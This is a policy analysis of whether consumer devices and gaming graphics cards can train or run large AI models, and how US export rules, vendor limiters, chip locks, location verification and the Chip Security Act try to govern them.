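Apple stopped publishing iPhone sales in units in 2018. Assume 230 million phones a year, which is close to what market researchers have estimated recently. Many new iPhones have an older or cheaper chip than the A20 Pro, so take the 2023 speed of 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second as the average. That is a TPP of 280, and the H100's is 15,832:

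230 million × 280 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 4.1 million H100-equivalents

If every phone had an A20 Pro, the total would be 8.1 million. Even the lower figure is about 2,000 times the arithmetic capacity of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3, and more than four times that of the three million RTX PRO 5500s that Nvidia might make in 2027. A regulator who only added up TPP would rank Apple among the world's largest suppliers of AI computing power.

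Yet nobody could train a large model on these phones, mainly because the connections between them are too slow. The 2 GB exchange from the earlier training example, which takes 4 milliseconds between H100s, would take more than 13 minutes over a home internet connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. For a model the size of V3, the equivalent exchange would take six days. The next section covers how far people have got with training methods that exchange data much less often.

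Memory is almost as serious a problem. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a phone with 12 GB could hold at most 750 million weights, and less in practice because the phone needs memory for other things. Training V3 would require dividing it among about 900 phones, which would have to exchange intermediate results within every step.

A phone that used 5 watts for AI would drain its battery in three or four hours, so owners would probably allow the work only at night while the phone was charging. Running for eight hours a day would reduce the 4.1 million H100-equivalents to about 1.4 million. Heat would reduce the total further, since phones slow down when they get hot. Apple advertises up to 40 percent better sustained performance for the iPhone 18 Pro, largely thanks to its cooling.

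Finally, the phones belong to many millions of people. Apple could send training software to all of them, but it could hardly keep this secret, because owners would notice their phones getting warm and using a lot of data. Anyone else would first have to persuade the owners or break into their phones.

A phone can still run a small model for its owner, and phones, laptops and small desktops together do a great deal of this work. A government that wanted to limit all AI use, not only the training of large models, would have to take them into account.

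### Desktops in racks

The argument about phones doesn't apply to desktops that one company buys in bulk, because they have a single owner, run on mains power, can hold large models and can exchange data over cables. According to Fstoppers' *Apple's New Mac Studio Gets M5 Ultra, 512 GB of Memory*, the new Mac Studio has Thunderbolt 5 connections of up to 120 gigabits per second and supports RDMA, a data-centre technique that lets one computer read another's memory directly. At that speed, sending 2 GB takes about 0.13 seconds, which is more than 30 times as long as the same transfer takes between H100s but 6,000 times faster than between phones.

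About six Mac Studios with the M5 Ultra match one H100 in arithmetic speed, and together they have more than twice its memory bandwidth. They start at $5,499 each, according to Fstoppers, so six cost about $33,000, roughly the price of an H100 and its share of a server. This comparison favors the Macs because it leaves out the higher price of the 512 GB version and the work of connecting and maintaining six computers. But it suggests that a company that couldn't get H100s could run large models on desktops without paying an exorbitant price.

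Such machines can also be racked in data centres, where Amazon has rented out Mac minis since 2020, mainly to developers who build apps for Apple devices. The clearest case of bulk use for AI is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. When Apple introduced it in 2024, the company said that the servers ran on its own chips. Press reports identified the chip as the M2 Ultra, which Apple was also selling in the Mac Studio. A chip designed for desktops was thus doing inference in a data centre without first being rebuilt in a workshop.

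The data-centre criterion might not catch a product sold for AI, because makers can advertise AI without mentioning data centres. Apple (2026) calls the Mac Studio "the ultimate desktop for on‑device AI". According to Peddie's *AMD is ready to ship Halo*, AMD presents the Ryzen AI Halo as a platform for AI developers, not as a consumer PC. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark for desktop use but gave it the brand name of its AI servers.

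A criterion based on connection speed might work better. A phone on a mobile network would normally stay below the 1 GB/s limit on external links that the Bureau of Industry and Security outlined in 2023, but a Mac Studio, whose links run at up to 15 GB/s, would not.

### How the US rules treat phones and PCs

The US rules don't exempt phones as such. Most phones are classed as mass-market products with encryption, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule added a subcategory for such products whose chips reach the controlled performance. Phones avoid the restriction because their chips are slow enough and not meant for data centres. The A20 Pro has an estimated TPP of 750, less than a sixth of the 4,800 threshold. If phone chips keep doubling in speed every three years, they will reach that threshold around 2034.

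The rules also have two milder categories, one for chips and one for computers that contain them. The chip category starts at 8 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of the speed of the iPhone's neural engine in 2023. Products in these categories generally need no licence for China unless the buyer is military, but need one for a few countries under stricter sanctions.

A licence exception for "consumer communications devices" relaxes the rules for some of those countries. It dates from 2009 and now covers Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Syria, according to *§ 740.19 Consumer Communications Devices (CCD)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It does not cover China. The agency added the two milder AI categories in 2023 because, it said, they contain "low-level items" similar to others already eligible. Under the exception, items in those two categories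 can go only to Cuba and Syria, while ordinary phones and consumer computers in the older categories can go to all four countries.

The exception counts a product as "consumer" if shops sell it from stock to the general public without restriction and the user can install it without much help from the supplier. This retail test is easier to apply than one based on the maker's intentions, but a Mac Studio and an RTX 5090 would both pass. It sets no limit on speed or on the number of devices per customer. The lack of limits does little harm here because the exception covers only products from low-level categories and excludes many recipients. In Russia, for example, an exporter may supply independent non-governmental organizations and most private individuals, but not the government, organizations it controls or a long list of officials. A cap that used only the retail test would lack both safeguards.

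The November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover these machines or the RTX 4080. About 4,600 Mac Studios with the M5 Ultra would together reach the rule's threshold, but a data centre could give Chinese customers remote access to any number of them without triggering it.

That may change for the fastest desktops. Apple says the M5 Ultra's graphics processor has up to 4.5 times the AI speed of the M3 Ultra's, which came out a year and a half earlier. If the next model is twice as fast as the M5 Ultra, it will exceed the 4,800 threshold, and Apple will have to notify the US government before shipping a Mac Studio to a customer in China.

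## What has been trained and run on consumer hardware

By late 2026, people were running capable models on gaming cards every day and adapting finished models on them with some effort. They had also trained small models from scratch on these cards, but nobody had trained anything close to a frontier model.

### Running models on one card

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that one RTX 5090 can run open models that match the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights, which fits on the card in compressed form. The model scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024, seven months earlier.

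Benchmarks probably overstate how capable small models are. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The 12-month figure fits this explanation, as it comes from LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is more anecdotal. Ahmad Osman has run models on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, since the days of Llama 2. In a talk published by AI Engineer, he said the same card now runs Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Chinese models with 27 billion weights. He considers them better than Meta's Llama 3 405B, which came out in 2024 and has 15 times as many weights. In 4-bit form the Qwen models take up 13.5 GB, so an RTX 3090 can generate at most about 70 tokens a second with them.

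Osman's other example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model works through a task in many steps. He said no model on home hardware could do this properly until GLM 4.5 came out in July 2025, and even its smaller version needed four RTX 3090s. By the time of his talk, one card was enough.

He also predicted that by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk, a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026. AI Engineer reports that he called this conservative. The best open models are behind the closed ones, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap in cyber capabilities was 6 to 7 months in October 2026. If GLM 5.2 was about that far behind, a gaming card in late 2027 would be roughly two years behind the frontier, rather than the one year Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

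In either case, the owner of a gaming card depends on someone else to train the model and publish its weights. Some of the small models on Epoch AI's list were also trained on the answers of a much larger one, such as the versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. A cap that slowed the training of large models would therefore probably also slow the progress of models that run at home, with some delay. It would not affect models people have already downloaded.

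### Adapting a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at a company's paperwork. It takes far fewer operations than the original training, so the usual obstacle is memory. Training all the weights of a 27-billion-weight model takes 432 GB, at 16 bytes per weight. A common shortcut is to freeze the original weights in 4-bit form and train only a small number of added ones. The frozen weights then take 13.5 GB and 100 million added weights take another 1.6 GB, so the job can fit on a 24 GB gaming card.

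Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, takes much more computing. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and computers can do it for different problems without exchanging data. Reinforcement learning is therefore much easier to spread over the internet than ordinary training.

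The American company Prime Intellect tried this in spring 2025. It started with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, and let outsiders contribute computers. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how it worked:

- A central cluster sent the current weights, 62 GB in all, to the contributors. This took 14 minutes on average.
- The contributors' computers wrote 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming.
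- Prime Intellect checked samples of the answers to catch anyone who had used a cheaper model or cut the answers short.
- The central cluster updated the weights, which took about 22 minutes. Meanwhile the contributors worked on the next batch with slightly outdated weights, so the slow connections caused little delay.

The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster, or roughly 80 percent of the total. According to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four RTX 3090s was enough to take part. Four of these cards have 96 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the model, which takes up about 64 GB. But some contributors supplied whole servers of H100s, so although the run shows that gaming cards can take part in this kind of training, it doesn't show that they could have replaced the H100s at the same speed.

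The new model was only slightly better than the old one. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a programming test from 66.1 to 67.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The method worked technically, but the result is weak evidence that volunteers could make a large improvement this way.

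Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 over the internet from an existing model with 36 billion weights. The training used computers in several data centres rather than gaming cards, although the finished model is small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards.

### Why slow connections waste computing power

In ordinary training, chips combine their corrections after every step, and home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which took roughly 235,000 steps to train, would take 5,000 years at typical upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

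The simplest remedy is to exchange data less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each computer takes up to 500 training steps on its own before combining its results with the others'. This cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500 and makes the model only slightly worse. The computers' versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, and this does more harm as the number of computers grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one computer to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued to 10,000 computers, they would need six times as many operations as a data centre to train an equally good model.

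Developers also make each exchange smaller. The computers can send corrections in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest corrections and save the rest for later. Both steps lose some information, but the methods can be combined. Epoch AI expects that together they would allow much larger training runs over the internet than anyone has tried.

Basic DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model, which limits a gaming card with 32 GB to training models of about 2 billion weights, at 16 bytes each. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by having each participant train only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

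Pluralis, a company that organises training runs with volunteers, splits the model into stages of a few layers each. Each card holds one stage and passes its results to a card holding the next. This means no card has to fit the whole model in memory, but it creates more traffic because the cards must exchange data for every batch of text, not only when they combine corrections.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. The model represents each token as 5,120 numbers, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of data at the end of each stage. Sending this over a connection of 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds, while a card needs about 0.3 seconds for the calculation. Pluralis therefore designed the layers so that about 50 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120. This reduces the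 transfer time to about 0.03 seconds under ideal conditions.

Several cards hold copies of the same stage. To keep these copies similar, the cards average a random 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps, and they continue training during the transfer. In the real run, a contributor's card typically spent 0.28 seconds computing on each batch and 0.14 seconds waiting for data.

### Models trained from scratch

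The table lists recent training runs that relied wholly or partly on gaming cards. The number of operations for Pluralis-8B comes from Avraham and colleagues. The others are estimates that use the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | Over 1,700 consumer-grade cards, connected over the internet | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
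| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines and Pluralis's own, connected over the internet | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Puro-2B | Published August 2026 | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 24 and later 96 RTX 5090s in one cluster | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | Mixed, connected over the internet | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

**Puro-2B** is the best test of what gaming cards can do with a good network. Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained the model at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory in China. They used servers with eight RTX 5090s each and connected them with InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network. They also modified Nvidia's software so that the cards could exchange data more directly.

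With 24 cards, each did 238 trillion useful operations per second, which is 73 percent of its theoretical speed for the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used. With 96 cards, the speed fell to 192 trillion, or 59 percent, because the cards spent more of their time combining corrections. That is still respectable, but the model was small, and Luo and colleagues had to divide even that model between two cards and later among four.

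The training took 17.6 days and 22,514 card-hours, valued at $6,900. That figure covers only the final run, not experiments, failed attempts, data preparation or salaries. The finished model was better on average than Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, from 2024, and came close to its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Luo and colleagues also compare the cost of arithmetic on different cards:

| Card | 16-bit operations per second | Cost per hour | Operations per dollar |
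|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | $1.79 | 0.63 × 10¹⁸ |
| H200 | 990 trillion | $4.00 | 0.89 × 10¹⁸ |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 504 trillion | $1.89 | 0.96 × 10¹⁸ |
| RTX 5090 | 210 trillion | $0.31 | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ |

The prices that make the RTX 5090 look 2.7 times as cost-effective as the H200 aren't comparable. The first three are rental prices, which include the owner's profit and idle time. The RTX 5090 price is the researchers' own cost for hardware and electricity, spread over five years. On these figures, the RTX 5090 is cheaper per operation only if an H200 costs more than about $1.46 an hour. Over five years that is $64,000, almost twice the cost of an H100 and its share of a server. A company that can buy data-centre chips and keep them busy probably saves nothing by using gaming cards.

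The comparison matters more to people who can't buy Nvidia's newer data-centre chips. Luo and colleagues write that "policy and cost constraints" put those chips out of their reach.

**Node0** was Pluralis's first public run. Volunteers could join with a consumer card with only 16 GB of memory, according to *node0*, the project's software page. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs took part, some over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Computers dropped out so often that some cards could average their corrections with only 10 percent of the others in their group. The model was trained on about five tokens of text per weight, compared with 700 for Puro-2B, so the run was more a test of the system than a way to produce a useful model.

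The **Pluralis-8B** run lasted 40 days and needed 19 times as many operations as Node0. For the same theoretical hardware speed, it processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have with a similar model. The cards did useful work at about 24 percent of their theoretical speed.

Avraham and colleagues compared the model with one they trained on a reliable cluster for about half as long. The cluster version learned slightly better over that period. Both versions used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from dropouts and mismatched hardware, but not any from the compression.

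The description of the contributors' hardware as predominantly consumer GPUs is only partly true. Of the 330 contributed machines, 55 percent had RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a server card. By late June, the two gaming cards were in about 40 percent of the machines online, and the L40S had become the most common model. The typical machine had 504 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming PC, so many contributors were presumably using servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud companies and rental marketplaces.

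Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran the first and last stages entirely on 24 of its own machines and placed another 20 in the stages between. The 24 machines averaged 504 trillion operations per second, exactly the speed of an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. If the other 20 were the same, Pluralis provided more than half of the total computing power.

Some of the larger training runs over the internet used data-centre chips. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on H100 servers in several countries. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, twice as many as Pluralis-8B. Each server worked alone for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from training that a large cloud company spreads over several of its own sites. Neither kind depends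 on consumer chips, so the growth of decentralised training is by itself little evidence of what gaming cards can do.

### A run of 10²⁵ operations on gaming cards

All these models are tiny by the standards of leading AI companies. To see what a large one would take, suppose someone wants to do 10²⁵ operations on RTX 4090s. That is the level above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risks. In the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training, an RTX 4090 does 165 trillion operations per second. Assume that it achieves 30 percent of this speed:

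10²⁵ ÷ (165 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 6,400 years

One card would need 6,400 years, while about 25,000 cards would need three months. Those cards would cost about $40 million at the launch price of $1,599 and draw roughly 11 megawatts at full power. About 4,300 H100s at the same 30 percent could also finish in three months.

The assumption of 30 percent is reasonable because it lies between the 24 percent that Pluralis measured over the internet and the 59 percent that Luo and colleagues measured in their larger cluster. Newer cards would reduce the number needed. If each card performed 192 trillion useful operations per second, as in Puro-2B's 96-card cluster, 6,600 RTX 5090s could do the work in three months. At $0.31 per card per hour, this would cost about $4.5 million.

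These figures are too optimistic because they treat the cards as if they could work independently. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, so 10²⁵ operations would produce a model with about 290 billion weights. Training one copy at 16 bytes per weight takes 4.6 TB of memory, or about 190 RTX 4090s. The 25,000 cards would form about 130 groups, each with its own copy. If the groups exchanged data over the internet with DiLoCo, Epoch AI's trend suggests that they would need about 2.6 times as many operations, which brings the total to more than 60,000 cards. The cards within each group would also lose time passing data from stage to stage.

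A better network would avoid much of this loss, but the cards would then have to be in the same building, with industrial power and cooling. That would make the project a data centre full of gaming cards, which an inspector could find in much the same way as any other data centre.

Hardware failures would add to the training time. Avraham and colleagues point out that the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A cluster with more cards, made for home use, would probably be interrupted more often. The calculation also leaves out the experiments before a large run and the reinforcement learning after it. On the other hand, better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

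Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and early 2024, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations each. As of mid-2026, the largest known training run in its overview was that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Matching that run in three months would take about 1.3 million RTX 4090s, even if slow connections between the cards caused no losses. The computing power used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would take around 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or almost 13 million RTX 4090s running for three months.

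### What a limit on data-centre chips would miss

These numbers are somewhat reassuring for anyone worried only about the largest models. Training Pluralis-8B took about one sixteen-thousandth as many operations as training Grok 4. Epoch AI found that decentralised training, including runs on data-centre chips, was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough computing power to do so before 2030.

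The main uncertainty is how many people would take part. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their home computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Pluralis-8B attracted far fewer people. Machines at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 of them got in. Others may not have applied because the run accepted only about 60 contributors at a time, but 612 machines is still far fewer than 25,000 cards.

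Decentralised training is a bigger problem for a government that wants to limit what AI can do in general. Epoch AI concludes that it restricts the reach of regulation whose enforcement depends on finding large data centres. The same applies to regulation that depends on recognising data-centre chips, because a determined group with a few thousand gaming cards could train models much larger than Pluralis-8B.

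Reinforcement learning makes chips for inference useful for training too. In INTELLECT-2, about 80 percent of the computing was inference, and Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to rise as models attempt harder problems, because fewer of the answers will be useful for training. A frontier company could therefore do much of its reinforcement learning on cards without fast connections between them and keep its data-centre chips for updating the weights.

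Volunteers at home would be poorly suited to this. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 is far too large for one gaming card, and sending it out in 8-bit form at the speed of INTELLECT-2's network would take two and a half hours each time, compared with 14 minutes for INTELLECT-2's own model. The company would also be giving its weights to strangers. A company that fills its own building with graphics cards would avoid these problems. Chinese companies reportedly plan to use the RTX PRO 5500 for inference, which could include writing answers to train their next models.

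Small models are also useful for research. Luo and colleagues used their gaming cards to compare training methods as well as to train one model. In one comparison, they used the better texts later in training and averaged several late versions of the model's weights. They estimated that the standard method would have needed 2.4 times the budget to do as well. Not every improvement found in a model with 2 billion weights carries over to one a hundred times as large, so developers have to test the promising ones again at larger scale. But a company can do the early screening on 96 gaming cards and save its data-centre chips for the methods that do well.

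## Attempts to make gaming cards unfit for other work

If a gaming card couldn't do AI work well, it would matter less who bought it or how Nvidia had marketed it. Nvidia has tried several times to keep its gaming cards out of other markets, usually to protect the supply for gamers or its own sales of more expensive products. Researchers and members of Congress have since proposed stronger measures, although the main bill before Congress would not apply to gaming cards.

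### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners earned coins by repeating one calculation. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) that a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would mine at about half speed. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, slowed it down when it detected specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards, called CMP.

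Detecting mining was feasible because all Ethereum miners ran the same public algorithm, which is very different from a game's workload. AI would be much harder to detect because games also use neural networks for DLSS, so a limiter would have to tell one neural network from another.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared the limiter to copy protection and warned that miners needed to alter only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. According to TechPowerUp (2021), an Nvidia spokesman responded that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent this.

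The limiter failed less than three weeks after the card went on sale, when Nvidia itself released a test driver for developers that lacked the limit. It passed the handshake because it was genuine Nvidia software. According to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*, a leak of this kind compromises the protection forever. Nvidia could change only the cards it hadn't yet sold, which it did from May 2021. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed on the new cards within months and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum abandoned mining that September.

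The limiter hurt gamers who mined as a hobby, as Vortez's *RTX 3060's Crypto Mining Capabilities to be Kneecapped at Launch* pointed out. Vortez also objected that selling the same GPUs under two names did nothing about the shortage of manufacturing capacity. Nvidia said the mining cards used chips that didn't meet the specifications for a gaming card. That may have been true of many of them, but restricting finished cards can't increase the supply of wafers.

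### The licence clause against data centres

Nvidia had already tried a legal barrier. Around the end of 2017, it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers. The Register (2018) reported that the drivers were now "not licensed for datacenter deployment, except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". The licence therefore allowed only miners to use gaming cards in data centres, though Nvidia would try to discourage miners three years later.

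The Register found a copy of the licence from 31 December 2017 that lacked the clause. In a forum post, *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, the computer builder Lambda dates the change to 30 November and explains that the clause covers only drivers released afterwards. Owners could therefore keep using an old driver, but a new card normally needs a new driver.

Nvidia explained that it hadn't built its gaming cards for data centres. Many customers suspected that Nvidia wanted them to buy its more expensive cards, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Computing's *Nvidia licensing kills off Geforce for data centres* compares a gaming card at £800 with a V100 data-centre card at £10,000.

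Computing also describes how Nvidia had earlier used the hardware to limit gaming cards' speed in double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. Machine learning works well with much shorter numbers, so the limit lost its effect as machine learning spread, and data-centre owners filled rooms with gaming cards.

The licence clause is hard to enforce, partly because Nvidia didn't define "datacenter". Lambda thought the term couldn't reasonably cover a small rack of servers in an office. TechPowerUp reported soon after the change that Nvidia had begun enforcing the clause. But in *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a cloud company named businesses that openly rented out GeForce cards, including one that advertised its membership of Nvidia's programme for start-ups. The reply confirmed that such use violates the licence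 but didn't explain how those businesses could continue.

The clause doesn't restrict people who play games at home. But it is a poor substitute for an export rule, because only Nvidia can enforce it and Nvidia's interest is commercial. Nvidia earns more when a customer switches from gaming cards to data-centre chips, but if it can't legally sell those chips to a Chinese customer, it gains little by suing over rebuilt gaming cards. The clause may still support Nvidia's case that it doesn't market gaming cards for data centres.

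### Slower AI on the cards for China

Nvidia cut the RTX 5090's AI speed by 29 percent for the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. The cut applies to all tensor arithmetic, including what games use, so Nvidia didn't need to detect what the card was being used for. It slows training and serving many users, but hardly affects games or a language model serving one person.

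Shortly before the card's release, reports described much harsher locks. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, the card would lock after "3 seconds" of certain work, and owners couldn't overclock it or use several cards together. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* reported the same, but both articles rely on one user of the Chinese forum Chiphell. There seems to be no published test that confirms or refutes the claim for the cards that went on sale. A lock on all AI work is hard to believe because it would also interrupt DLSS.

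A lock on using several cards together is more plausible because, as HotHardware notes, games have largely stopped supporting multi-card computers. Such a lock would mainly hurt people who render films or 3-D scenes. It would also block servers like the ones with eight RTX 5090s that Luo and colleagues used to train Puro-2B. It would not affect inference on a single card, and if it only counted the cards inside one computer, a buyer could get around it by connecting eight computers with one card each.

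Owners have recovered some of the speed that Nvidia removed from the earlier RTX 4090 D. TechPowerUp compared tests by two Asian hardware sites. Expreview gained only 3.7 percent by overclocking a Zotac card, while HKEPC got an Asus card to match an ordinary RTX 4090. HKEPC concluded that Nvidia stops card makers from presetting higher speeds but doesn't stop owners from overclocking the cards themselves.

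The blocks that Nvidia switched off in the RTX 4090 D stayed off in these tests. A limit in the driver or firmware would be easier to remove. HWCooling warns that Chinese institutions, unlike Ethereum miners, could use espionage to get what they need.

China can also block a card that the United States allows Chinese gamers to buy. In May 2026, Chinese customs told card makers and logistics companies that it would not approve imports of the RTX 5090 D V2, a version of the RTX 5090 D with less memory, according to Peddie in *Second best not good enough, says China*.

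### Chips that connect only to a fixed group

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, looked for locks strong enough to justify exempting a chip from export controls. Their 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes a "fixed set", a small group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but not with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had sketched the same idea in 2023, with a limit of 1 GB/s on outside connections.

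The manufacturer could give each chip a secret key and a permanent list of partners. When someone connects two chips, each uses its key to sign a random number sent by the other. If the signatures belong to listed partners, the link runs at full speed; otherwise it stays slow. At 1 GB/s, the 2 GB exchange from the earlier training example would take 2 seconds, compared with 4 milliseconds over an H100's NVLink. A customer could use one group of partnered chips normally but would struggle to combine fifty groups into a training cluster.

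A gaming card would be a group of one, and the 1 GB/s limit suits it poorly. Games load textures through the card's slot, and under the limit, filling 24 GB of memory would take 24 seconds instead of less than one. The limit would therefore have to apply only to data leaving the card. Most games send little data back, since the picture goes straight to the monitor. But many gaming laptops pass finished frames through the main processor, which takes about 2 GB/s at 4K resolution and 60 frames per second. Film editors and 3-D artists would also notice the limit.

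However, 1 GB/s is high by the standards of recent decentralised training. Pluralis designed its 8.6-billion-weight model for connections of 200 megabits per second, a fortieth of that limit. Inference needs even less. If a language model represents each token as 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, a card that holds some of its layers must pass on only 16 kilobytes per token, so 1 GB/s is enough for about 60,000 tokens a second. A fixed set would therefore make ordinary training on gaming cards much slower, but Chinese companies could still run large models on them.

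A software developer writing as struct (2024) objected that such proposals are conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), which stops people from copying films. In both cases the person trying to break the lock owns the device and has plenty of time. A reasonable reply is that a pirate has to break a film's protection only once and can then copy it for free, whereas chips with individual keys would have to be broken one at a time. The mining limiter lacked this advantage because one driver unlocked every card.

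The lock would need to be part of the chip's design, so it could not apply to cards people already own. Manufacturers would also need a reason to develop it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggested that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, extends the approach to checking how developers use AI hardware.

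### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tries to establish which country a chip is in, without changing its performance. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Under the leading proposal, "landmark" servers around the world would instead send signals to the chips and time the replies, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

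Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, round trip, it can be at most 500 kilometres away, and China is much further. A smuggler can make a chip seem more distant by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell most countries apart.

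The method also has to verify which chip is responding. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access might extract the chip's secret key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer in Singapore that uses the key to impersonate the chip. The paper proposes identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, which would be harder to move to another machine than a key.

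Estimates of the cost vary. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET found that combining delay measurements with physical inspections would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the method's significant shortcomings had received too little attention.

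### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters use such checks. As introduced in May 2025, the bill defined the chips it covered by their place on the export control list, which would apparently have included the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). But supporters have insisted that they always had only data-centre GPUs in mind, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

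The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (*GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, The Ripon Advance). In June its sponsor offered a version for the annual defence bill that excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Unlike the exclusion in the export rules, this one has no speed limit, so even an RTX 5090 would escape tracking, as would the RTX PRO 5500 as long as it counts as a workstation card. The bill therefore relies on how chips are labelled, although rebuilt gaming cards have already made those labels unreliable.

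For the chips it covers, the June text gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. The department could choose among on-site audits, declarations by trusted companies, delay measurements and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's version for its long deadlines and for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

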